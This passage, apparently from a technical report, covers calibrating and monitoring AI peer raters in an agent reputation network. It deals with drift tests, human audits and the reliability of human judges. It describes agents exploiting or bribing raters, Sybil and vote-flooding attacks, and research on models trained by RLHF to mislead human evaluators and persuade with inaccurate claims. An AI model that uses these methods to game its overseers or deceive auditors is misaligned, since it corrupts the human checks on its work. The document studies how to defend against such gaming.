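If the rater passes 82% of the agent's translations, then h = (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80. The network can calculate this even if nobody has audited that agent. However, the division magnifies errors, especially for raters that are poor at telling good work from bad. The peers in the first example passed 99% of good work and 64% of bad work, so an error of one percentage point in their average becomes almost three points in h.

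Dawid and Skene proposed such tables in 1979, for doctors who disagreed about the same patients. Their method can work without any known answers. It estimates the right answers from the raters' verdicts, uses them to estimate each rater's error table, uses the tables to improve the answers, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. This is risky for AI raters because the standard version treats raters' errors as independent once the right answer is known. If most raters pass polished but wrong translations, the method will probably classify those translations as good and the few raters who fail them as unreliable. Human audits prevent this on the audited items by supplying the right answers.

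**Thin records.** Some raters will have very few audits. If people find that a rater was wrong on two of its four audited items, an error rate of 50% is a poor estimate. Shrinkage pulls such estimates towards the average of all raters:

estimated error rate = (errors + m × average error rate) / (audits + m)

With an average error rate of 10% and m = 20, a rater that was wrong on 2 of 4 items gets an estimated error rate of (2 + 2) / 24 = 17%. A rater that was wrong on 100 of 200 items gets 46%, because its own record outweighs the average. The value of m should be larger when raters are more alike.

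But shrinkage treats a rater without a record as probably typical, and in an open network it may be a Sybil. A bad rater could return under a new name and have its estimated error rate reset to the average of 10%. The network should therefore shrink its estimates for unvetted newcomers towards a much higher error rate, even though this is unfair to honest ones.

Pooling assumes that each rater makes errors at the same rates for every agent it rates, whereas auditing each agent separately requires no assumptions about the raters. The assumption fails when an agent bribes the rater or writes in a style the rater likes, so agents that have learned to exploit the rater gain the most from it. Suppose the rater passes 60% of one agent's bad translations instead of its usual 30%. If people would pass 63% of that agent's work, the rater passes about 82% of it, and the pooled table converts this to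 a score of 0.80.

Separate tables for different types of work reduce the problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into its estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs. An operator can likewise use separate tables for legal and medical translations, but a table for every agent would again require 200,000 audits.

It can, however, use a few audits per agent to look for large violations. If the pooled table is right about the agent in the example, people should fail one or two of 20 translations that the rater passed. If the agent is exploiting the rater, they should fail about five. Twenty audits are too few to score an agent, but they can often show that it needs 200 of its own. Checking all 1,000 agents this way would take 20,000 audits, so an operator with less time could start with the agents that are about to win large contracts.

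## Detecting drift between AI ratings and human assessments

The translation agent's corrected score of 0.77 depends on a gap that people measured once. On 200 audited translations, peers passed 91% and people passed 78%, a gap of 0.13. If the peers become more lenient next month and the gap grows to 0.23, the network will still subtract 0.13, and the agent's score will be 0.10 too high. Drift is a change over time in this gap between AI ratings and human assessments of the same items.

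Drift is a change in the gap between peer and human pass rates. The correction removes a constant gap, however large. The agent's work can also change without drift. If the agent gets worse, and peers pass 81% of its work while people pass 68%, the gap is still 0.13 and the agent's score should fall.

But a change in the work can also change the gap, even if the raters stay the same. The peers in the example pass 99% of the translations that people pass and 64% of those that people fail. If people come to pass only half of the agent's work, peers who keep to those rates will pass 81% of it. The gap grows to 0.31 because there is more bad work for them to miss. *PromptOps* (2026) defines "judge drift" as a fixed AI judge's loss of agreement with people when the stream of cases changes. This counts as drift because the old correction no longer works, even though no software update caused it.

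### Which measure shows which change

The mean gap can stay the same while the ratings lose most of their value. Suppose people audit 200 translations in each of two periods:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Both passed it | 154 | 146 |
| Only peers passed it | 28 | 36 |
| Only people passed it | 2 | 10 |
| Both failed it | 16 | 8 |
| Mean gap | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Agreement | 85% | 77% |
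| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Net detection rate | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Peers made eight more mistakes in each direction, and these cancel out in the mean. Chance-corrected agreement, measured here with Cohen's kappa, shows the change. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With these pass rates, chance alone would produce 0.91 × 0.78 + 0.09 × 0.22 = 72.96% agreement, so 85% is only about 12 percentage points better than chance and 77% only about 4.

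*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) prefers the net detection rate, which in this example is the share of good work that peers pass minus the share of bad work that they pass. Chance-corrected agreement can change merely because good work becomes more or less common, while the net detection rate changes only if the raters' error rates do. It also shows how much of a real change in quality reaches the ratings. The net detection rate here was 0.35, so when people's pass rate fell 28 points, from 78% to 50%, the peers' pass rate fell only about 10 points.

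The order of the agents can change while the mean gap and the average score stay the same. Suppose people give three agents 80, 70 and 60, and peers give them 90, 80 and 70. Later, peers give them 70, 80 and 90. The mean gap is 10 points both times, but the rank correlation has gone from 1 to −1, and a client who hires the agent with the highest peer rating now gets the one people rated lowest.

In practice, too, these measures can differ on how much a judge has drifted. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had AI judges score the same texts before and after a change. Giving a judge a stricter prompt lowered its overall scores for summaries by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 26% of the scores stayed exactly the same, but the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.84. Replacing the judge with a different model raised the scores for verbosity by only 0.07, but the correlation was 0.46. Subtracting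 a constant would correct much of the first change but little of the second.

An average over all work can also hide drift in one part of it. If legal translations make up a tenth of the audits and their gap grows by 0.30, the overall gap grows by only 0.03. The operator therefore needs separate results for each type of work and language, and ideally for each family of rater models.

### How many audits it takes

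To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ from a known baseline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, people need to carry out about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

audits, where the variance is that of the gap from item to item. It was 0.133 for the translation agent, so a shift of 0.05 requires 7.84 × 0.133 / 0.0025 ≈ 417 audits.

| Shift in the gap | Audits needed | Time at 50 audits a week |
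|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 104 | 2 weeks |
| 0.05 | 417 | More than 8 weeks |
| 0.02 | 2,607 | A year |

A network that produces 10,000 ratings a day would issue over 580,000 ratings before it could expect to notice a shift of 0.05.

The baseline is also uncertain, because the gap measured in the first 200 audits has a standard error of 0.026. With a baseline this imprecise, no number of later audits would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05. Reaching that chance with equal numbers of audits before and after would take about 834 in each period.

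Testing each type of work separately can detect drift much faster when only one type is affected. In the legal example, a test on all audits would need about 1,160 audits, or 23 weeks, to detect the overall shift of 0.03. A test on legal audits alone would need roughly a dozen to detect a shift of 0.30, which takes less than three weeks at five legal audits a week. Li found the same pattern when he simulated a mild fall in quality on a single topic. A pooled test never detected the fall at any of the three sampling rates he tried, while a monitor with a separate test for each topic could detect it at the same rates.

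### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

Nobody knows when drift will start, so an operator will want to test every week. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. Tests that reuse earlier audits aren't independent, which lowers the figure, but it stays far above 5%.

Li tested a common version of this practice, which compares recent audits with the baseline each time a new audit arrives. In one dataset, it raised false alarms on 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, and in another, on 67%. When there was a real change, some alarms came before the change.

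An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often someone looks. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Before each audit, choose the size of the bet, λ.
3. After the audit, multiply the stake by 1 + λ(D − 0.13), where D is 1 if only peers passed the item, −1 if only people passed it, and 0 if they agreed.
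4. Raise an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

With λ = 0.5, the stake grows by 43.5% when only peers pass an item, shrinks by 6.5% when peers and people agree, and shrinks by 56.5% when only people pass it. If nothing has changed, these outcomes occur on 14%, 85% and 1% of audits, and the stake stays the same on average. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 20 can therefore check it every day for years with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

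If the gap doubles to 0.26, because peers alone now pass 27% of items, the stake grows by about 4% per audit. It typically reaches 20 after around 73 audits, or a week and a half.

With a fixed bet, the stake slowly shrinks while the gap is stable. After 500 uneventful audits it would be about 0.0006, and detecting the same doubling of the gap would then take around 256 audits. The operator could restart the test every quarter and raise the threshold to 80, which keeps the risk of a false alarm over the whole year at 5%. More refined versions choose λ from earlier audits, so they bet little while nothing seems to be changing. To detect a shrinking gap as well, the operator needs a second bet in the other direction and has to double both thresholds.

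### Why validity comes from random audits

Gao, Hu and colleagues use bets of this kind to estimate the average human label. Their method runs a separate bet against each possible value of the average, and its interval contains the values that no bet has yet ruled out. In simulations with 10,000 items and audit rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, the intervals contained the true average at least as often as guaranteed. When the researchers calculated a single interval at the end, it was 0.070, 0.049 and 0.039 wide at those rates, respectively.

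The guarantee also held when the researchers made all three AI judges score too high, as it had when the judges shared errors. The method draws the audits at random and reweights the human labels to match, so the labels average out to the true human average whatever scores the judges give. It also compares the judges' scores on audited items with their scores on all items, and random selection makes that difference zero on average. The quality of the judges therefore affects only the width of the interval, which is narrower when the judges are good.

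This method assumes that the kind of work and the human standard stay the same, so it doesn't detect drift by itself. If agreement with people falls from 85% to 77% halfway through, the estimate will describe a mixture of the two periods. An operator could still use it as an alarm by fixing 85% as the baseline and checking whether that value ever falls outside the interval. If the baseline is right and nothing has changed, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%. After an alarm, the operator would have to start a new estimate.

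### Two monitored judges

Netflix and Meta have each described how they monitor AI judges in their own products. Netflix uses its judges to check short explanations of why it recommends a film or series. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe the weekly routine:

1. They draw about 300 explanations, with fixed shares for those that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed. The sample favours newer titles, where they expect drift first.
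2. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct.
3. They calculate how well the judge and each individual rater match the majority. They do this for good explanations, for bad ones, and for the reasons behind rejections.
4. An alarm follows if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, either in the full sample or among new titles.
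5. After an alarm, software rewrites the judge's instructions using the enlarged set of human ratings. A person reviews the new version before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one in case it has to go back.

The moving threshold avoids penalising the judge for a week of items that people also find difficult, but it makes the alarm less sensitive when the raters are unreliable. If three raters score 90%, 85% and 80%, the judge has to reach 75%. If they score 95%, 80% and 65%, it has to reach only 50%. The rule also tests the judge's current score rather than how much it has changed, so in the first case a judge could fall from 90% to 76% without triggering the alarm.

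No alarm occurred during the five-week test, so the response to one hasn't been tested live. The weekly reviews were still useful because people found faults that the measures didn't reveal. For example, some explanations met every criterion but were confusing, and some compared stand-up comedians from very different cultures because their shows had similar tags. When such a fault recurs, the company's writers revise the guidelines that the raters and the judge follow.

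At Meta, the judge assesses conversations between customers and business chatbots. One person first labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. If the label matches the verdict, it is final; otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and experts can overrule them. The company also puts conversations with known answers into the raters' normal queue without telling them.

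At Meta, an alarm goes off when measured accuracy falls below the expected level. The alarm can lead to an investigation of both the human raters and the judge, since either could be at fault. In two of these investigations, Meta raised the share of failures that raters found from 58% to 80% on one product, and the share of gaps they found in a business's information from 24% to 81% on another.

In the first audit against stronger human reviewers, the judge's net detection rate for failures caused by the chatbot's own limitations was −0.022, slightly worse than guessing, after more than a year in use. Its separate components had all looked acceptable. The rate rose to 0.22, 0.33 and finally 0.550 in later audits. Luo and Gao don't credit the rise to any one change, because the guidelines, the judge, the raters' training and the audit sample all changed over the same period. Progress then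 levelled off, and eventually the human raters' labels fully matched the audit reference. Luo and Gao sensibly treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the raters, not that the raters had become perfect.

### When many agents rate one another

Both companies control the judge they monitor and know when they change it. A reputation network may have fifty raters, or thousands, and their owners can change them at any time. If an operator runs fifty independent tests, one per rater, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92%. Raising each test's threshold from 20 to 1,000 keeps the total risk at 5%. In the betting example, detecting a doubled gap would then take about 169 audits of that rater instead of 73.

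Grouping raters by model version reduces the number of tests and helps detect drift caused by model updates. If two hundred raters use the same model and its provider updates it, all of them may shift on the same day. A group test can detect this quickly because it combines their audits, although several ratings of the same translation provide less information than ratings of different translations.

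A network's scores can also drift when no rater changes. Suppose one rater's pass rate exceeds the human rate by 0.25 and another's by 0.05. If the network gives them 40% and 60% of the weight, the combined gap is 0.13. If trust then shifts towards the more lenient rater until it has 80% of the weight, the gap grows to 0.21. Tests on individual raters would not detect this drift, so the operator has to audit the final scores as well as the raters.

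Raters that see one another's ratings may also drift together, which is another reason to keep ratings sealed until every rater has submitted one.

### Which side moved

A growing gap doesn't show whether the AI raters became more lenient or people became stricter, but there are good reasons to suspect the models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders and found that strictness changed in every pair. Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four pairs, rising in two and falling in two. One update of Sonnet raised agreement, and the next lowered it by more, so an operator can't assume that a newer model is a better rater. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which tested twenty models as reviewers of scientific papers, recommends fixing and reporting the model version, and checking any score threshold against current human decisions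 for each version.

To check whether the judge has changed, Li has it repeatedly score a fixed set of items with human labels. The items and labels stay the same, so a shift in the judge's scores on this set must come from the judge. In his tests, the judge scored one of 200 such items after every fifth ordinary item. When he replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the system detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 fixed items, and one scored after every twentieth ordinary item, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

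The checks also have to be frequent enough to detect a change in the judge before other alarms go off. Li ran a separate test for a fall in the quality of the work, and a judge that suddenly became stricter could trigger that alarm first. With the smaller set, the system wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the work. With the larger set, he had the system wait for 300 more items after a quality alarm before attributing it to the work. With this delay, the system got the cause wrong in 10 of 120 runs on one dataset and in none on the other when he gave the judge a stricter prompt.

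A fixed set of human labels can't show whether people's judgments have changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested for such changes by having people rate the same idea twice. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each wave came from AI. The seventh was a human idea from a recent paper, which appeared unchanged in both waves without the researchers knowing it would be repeated. Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second wave.

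The AI ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the score for the unchanged human idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After subtracting each researcher's own change on the human idea, the AI ideas scored 0.156 points lower.

The title claims more than these numbers can support. The 95% interval for the rise of 0.44 runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average standard may not have changed. The interval for the corrected result on the AI ideas runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning might have helped a little. A study with one repeated idea would need about 200 researchers, instead of 63, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of 0.44. The evidence that individual ratings are unstable is stronger. When the same researcher rated the same idea twice, the reliability was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a change of less than about 4.4 points in one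 person's rating could easily be noise.

Even so, the design is useful for a reputation network. If both the AI raters and people rate a fixed set of items again, the operator can separate three explanations for a growing gap. Suppose the gap on new translations has grown from 0.13 to 0.23, and that at the start peers passed 91% of the fixed set and people passed 78%:

| Peers now pass | People now pass | Likely explanation |
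|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | The AI raters have become more lenient |
| 91% | 68% | People have become stricter |
| 91% | 78% | The new work is different |

Repeating the same items also requires fewer audits than using new ones, because the difficulty of each item cancels out. If people change 6% of their verdicts and nearly all the changes are from pass to fail, about 180 repeated items are enough to detect a shift of 0.05, compared with 417 new ones. The AI raters can easily repeat the whole set, but 180 human ratings take 30 hours.

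The repeated items should look like normal work. People may remember an item they have seen, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out that familiarity affected their results. An AI rater's owner may keep logs, so the rater could repeat its old answer. The set also becomes outdated as new types of work appear. An operator can replace a quarter of the items every three months and use the rest to link the old results to the new ones.

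### What to do after an alarm

The operator can freeze the scores at their last reliable values while people investigate. This limits the damage if the raters have suddenly become too lenient. But an agent that has just started to cheat keeps its good score, and an honest newcomer can't earn one. A freeze should therefore be short and cover only the affected type of work. For decisions that can't wait, a score based only on recent human verdicts is safer, although its margin of error will be large.

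If the raters still tell good work from bad about as well as before, recalibration is usually enough. The operator measures the new gap and uses it in the correction, leaving out old audits because they would hide the change. If 400 old audits have an average gap of 0.13 and 50 new ones have an average gap of 0.23, the average over all 450 is 0.14. The new audits alone give a better estimate but with a wide margin of error, about ±0.12 if peers and people now disagree on a quarter of the items. People should therefore audit many more items for a few weeks after an alarm.

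Recalibration can't restore raters' lost ability to tell good work from bad. When the net detection rate falls from 0.35 to 0.12, as in the earlier table, correcting the average leaves the ratings of individual translations nearly useless. If only some raters have deteriorated, the network can give them less weight. If they have all changed together, perhaps because they share a model, reweighting won't help, and the operator has to replace them or return to the old version. A replacement needs its own baseline, so it should rate the same items as the current raters for a while before its ratings count.

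When the repeated items show that people's ratings have changed, the operator shouldn't automatically adjust the AI raters to match. If people have become stricter because of better guidelines, they should rate the fixed set again to provide a new baseline, and the AI raters should follow the new guidelines. If people have become stricter by accident, they need retraining.

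## When the human judgment is itself unreliable

The score corrections, audit rates and drift tests in the previous sections all depend on human verdicts being correct. If everyone who audits the translation agent is too lenient by ten percentage points, its corrected score will be 0.87 instead of 0.77, and further audits will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong score. Auditors can also disagree with one another, be misled by a persuasive agent or let an AI do the judging. If anyone may vote, one person can vote under a thousand identities.

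### Disagreement limits what an AI rater can reach

Suppose each auditor gives the right verdict on a translation 90% of the time, and auditors make their mistakes independently. An AI rater that is always right will match a single auditor on only 90% of translations, so an operator who demands 95% agreement with one auditor would reject it. The same rater will match the majority of three auditors on 97% of translations and the majority of five on 99%.

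Random mistakes also distort the average. If 80% of the translations are good, single auditors would pass only 74%, because there are more good translations to fail by mistake than bad ones to pass by mistake. A majority vote of three auditors would pass 78%.

For ratings on a scale, the limit is called the noise ceiling. If ρ is the reliability of one person's rating (roughly, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items), the highest correlation an AI rater can expect with the average of k people is

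√( kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) calculated this ceiling for ratings of how safe places look in images. People disagreed so much that ρ was only 0.138, which put the ceiling at about 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The study averaged 7.4 ratings per image. Its model reached a correlation of 0.26, about a third of what was possible, so noise in the human ratings explains only part of the model's low correlation.

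How much human raters disagree varies widely between tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI answers with an average correlation of 0.967, so noise in the human ratings can't explain why an AI judge differs from them. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people who labelled the outcomes of scientific questions had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.17, while two frontier models agreed with each other at 0.60. Validating the models against each other would have made them look fairly reliable, even though there was no stable human standard to compare them with.

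Adding people usually helps more than adding models. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that a GPT-5 judge predicted a group's average opinion about as well as two randomly chosen members did, and better than 29 of the 36 individual participants. Averaging several AI judges helped only modestly, while a larger human committee did much better.

### Do human labels deserve precedence?

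Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that researchers shouldn't automatically prefer human labels when people and models disagree. They took classification tasks from fourteen political-science studies and drew 100 texts for each. They labelled the texts themselves, without discussing them, and gave thirteen models the same instructions.

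On the seven tasks where the three humans agreed most, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.61, and agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for every model except the oldest. On the other seven tasks, agreement among the humans fell to 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another mainly on the texts the humans disagreed about. On one task, clearer instructions raised agreement among the humans from about 0.27 to 0.64 and also brought most of the recent models closer to them.

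This is good evidence that an operator should fix vague instructions before blaming a rater, but weaker evidence for giving up human precedence. The three coders had no training or trial round, so a practised team would probably agree more, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. The texts also weren't written to please the models, whereas agents in a reputation network can learn which style AI raters favour. Equal agreement on neutral texts doesn't show that models would resist that style as well as people would.

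Some items will still have more than one defensible verdict. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a choice. If auditors pass 146 of 200 translations, fail 34 and find 20 ambiguous, the pass rate lies between 146/200 = 0.73 and 166/200 = 0.83. People may be unable to agree on any difference between an agent with a pass rate of 0.80 and one with 0.77.

### Agents can persuade the people who rate them

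Averaging more people's judgments doesn't help if the work misleads them all in the same direction. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training could produce this effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to give answers that score highly with a reward model, which usually imitates human ratings. Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results.

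After training, people approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted also rose, from 41% to 65% on the reading questions with a reward model built for the task.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the reward model never saw the passages, and that the model in training saw them cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could earn a reward only by learning to sound right. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human ratings or repair the other two set-ups, and they accept that optimising for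 human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment therefore gives little evidence of how often normal training has this effect. It is still relevant to reputation networks, because clients there often can't check the work, and persuasive agents will win more of it.

Evidence that AI can change people's minds is much stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere had people discuss a policy with either an AI or a human persuader. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI moved their opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters moved them by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

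Persuaders that made more factual claims tended to be more successful, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could barely tell the difference, and the share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect a network, because an auditor's verdict enters the score within minutes. But the study's conversations were about policy and typically lasted 14 minutes, while an auditor who reads a finished translation has no conversation with the translator. The results apply most directly to disputes, where an agent may argue its case before a human panel.

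Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. An operator could impose a similar limit by capping the length of an agent's submission, and could also have someone check its claims before the panel reads it. For ordinary audits, forbidding any contact between agent and auditor is simpler.

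### Feedback keeps people from trusting bad advice

An auditor who consults an AI assistant faces a similar risk. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered thirty reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one.

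| | Assistant with a perfect record persuaded people | Assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people didn't learn to prefer the good assistant. The questions were hard (students in an earlier test got 47% right when choosing between two options), so people had little knowledge with which to judge the advice. Auditors of specialist work may be in the same position.

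This suggests regularly giving auditors items with known answers and telling them afterwards how they did. Meta's hidden test conversations could be used for this as well as for measuring raters. The method works only for items with known answers, and quick feedback is often unavailable where a network needs human judgment most.

### The person may not be judging

A paid auditor can paste the work into a chatbot and submit its verdict. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who hire online workers to write answers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. They also cite an estimate that 30–40% of workers used language models for writing tasks, and a study in which 34% of workers on one platform admitted using them for open-ended questions. (Nine of the 155 people who answered the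 survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.)

These figures are for written answers. AI use could be less common for simple ratings because it saves less effort, but it would also be harder to detect. Researchers most often recognised it by writing style or unusually fast work, and a pass-or-fail verdict has no writing style to recognise.

If a third of the auditors submit the verdicts of an AI that judges as the peers do, the audits will show a gap of about 0.09 between peers and people instead of the true 0.13. The translation agent's corrected score will then be 0.81 instead of 0.77. Agreement between AI and human ratings will also seem to have improved, so an operator who sees a sudden improvement should check the auditors before reducing the audit rate.

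People can also approve work without checking it properly because they have too little time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Even before the models' RLHF training, the evaluators were wrong 41% to 43% of the time on questions with two options, only slightly better than guessing, although they earned twice as much for a correct verdict. A network that pays for ten minutes per audit should test whether that is enough, for instance by giving some auditors an hour and comparing the verdicts.

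One possible remedy is **proof of personhood**, which gives each person one credential, perhaps after an in-person meeting or a biometric scan, and lets them prove that they hold it without revealing their name. If it works, an attacker can no longer create 21 raters for six cents and has to rent 21 credentials from real people instead, which would cost $105 at $5 each.

But the credential shows only that a distinct person once enrolled, not that this person did the judging. Supervised audits give better evidence of who did the judging. An operator can have auditors work in a room without outside software and ask them for a short reason that cites the faulty passage. Both measures make each audit more expensive, but a network may get better information from 100 supervised audits than from 200 unsupervised ones.

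### Flooding an open vote

The more weight a network gives to human ratings, the more an attacker gains by faking them. In the first section's example, ten people gave an agent an average of 50 and AI raters gave it 90. Human ratings carried half the weight, so the agent scored 70. If its owner adds 90 fake human raters who each give it 100, the human average rises to 95 and the score to 92.5.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated an attacker who adds 20,000 votes to promote one model. Voting only in that model's own contests raised it by about four places on average. When the attacker also voted in contests between other models, the model rose by about ten places, because a model can climb the ranking when its rivals lose. These figures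 are close to an upper limit because the simulation makes the idealised assumption that the attacker knows which models it is voting on.

An operator can also inflate its score with honest votes by testing several agents and publishing only the best result. Suppose it privately enters ten identical agents, each with a true pass rate of 78%, and collects 100 human verdicts on each. Chance alone will spread their measured rates by about four points either way, and the best of the ten will score about 84% on average. If the operator publishes only that one, clients see a score about six points too high. The network can prevent this by discarding the trial votes and scoring the chosen agent on new ones, or by publishing the results of every agent entered.

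Flooding works because voters are self-selected. If the network picks items at random and draws auditors at random from a vetted pool, extra accounts have no effect unless they get into the pool. Open votes can still reveal problems that auditors miss, but a network should treat them as leads for an audit rather than as the anchor.

### Whose judgment counts

Even careful, independent auditors may represent only some of the people an agent affects. Suppose a network rates debt-collection agents, and all its seeds and auditors come from lenders. An agent that frightens people into paying debts they don't owe may get excellent ratings, even though nobody has compromised a seed and the auditors are accurate about what they care about.

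Community Notes, a system on the social network X, tries to prevent one group from deciding alone. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, an approach called bridging. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula, which predicts user u's rating of note n:

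r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. Their product is large when the two viewpoints match. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and the algorithm uses it as the note's score.

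In a simplified example with μ and i_u set to zero, 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have −1. All 80 in the larger group like note A, and nobody in the smaller group does. Seventy percent of each group likes note B.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Plain average | Bridging score, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

For note A, i_n + f_n = 1 and i_n − f_n = 0, so both are 0.5. The plain average favours note A because its supporters are more numerous, while bridging favours note B. (The real algorithm fits all the values together, so its numbers would differ.)

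An agent network could score agents in the same way, using ratings from clients who usually disagree. This would make flooding by one faction less effective. An attacker could still create fake accounts on both sides, have them disagree for months, and then have them all rate one agent highly.

### AI writers and human raters

Li and colleagues proposed that AI should also write notes, and that only people should decide which notes to show. They warned that AI writers trained to earn high ratings might become persuasive without being accurate, and that too many notes could overwhelm the raters. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

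Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 their own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for public display, while using 22% of the ratings. They also report that the daily number of approved notes from all sources rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers.

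An outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), was less favorable to an AI writer. Raters approved 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of human ones, but they rejected 1.1% of the AI's notes and 4.1% of human ones. The AI submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which makes the comparison unreliable.

Community Notes lets AI agents earn authority from human verdicts. An AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, the share of its recent notes that raters approved minus the share they rejected. Praise from other AI writers can't raise the quota. A writer may submit 50 notes a day at a hit rate of 10%, and 500 at 20%.

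Software nevertheless decides much of what people get to judge. The AI writer's filters discard most drafts, and another model deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. For 42% of posts with an approved note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues interpret this as human writers being satisfied with the AI's note. It could also mean that human writers gave up because the AI had proposed a note first.

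AI raters couldn't easily take over the remaining human role. In *GitSearch* (2026), a GPT-5.2 judge's scores for 300 notes correlated at only 0.449 with human helpfulness ratings. Under the squared-correlation rule for combining ratings, such a judge would reduce the human work by roughly 20%.

### What bridging can't do

Bridging measures how widely people accept a note, not whether it is true. Note A in the example might be correct but unwelcome to the smaller group. Still, Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But that study predates the AI writers, and therefore the risk that Li and colleagues described.

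Bridging also can't represent people who don't submit ratings. Suppose banks and small lenders disagree about most debt-collection agents, but both like the one that frightens debtors. That agent will get a high bridging score. Debtors have never rated anything, so the formula can't account for their views, and reweighting the lenders' ratings can't fix this.

The network therefore has to recruit debtors as auditors. If 90% of lenders and 10% of debtors approve of the agent, the calculation used for the notes gives it a score of 0.5, no matter how many lenders vote. Some outsiders are hard to recruit, such as people who don't know that an agent has made a decision about them. Somebody also has to decide which groups are affected, and no scoring formula can determine that.

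### Checkable questions and questions of value

A specialist with enough time can establish whether a translation gives the right dose of a medicine. The answer doesn't depend on who votes, so the network should then prefer the specialist's finding to any number of opinions. Sometimes the outcome is enough to judge the work without an expert, as when a program fails its tests or a forecast turns out wrong. The operator can also use such cases to find out which human raters are reliable and give them more weight.

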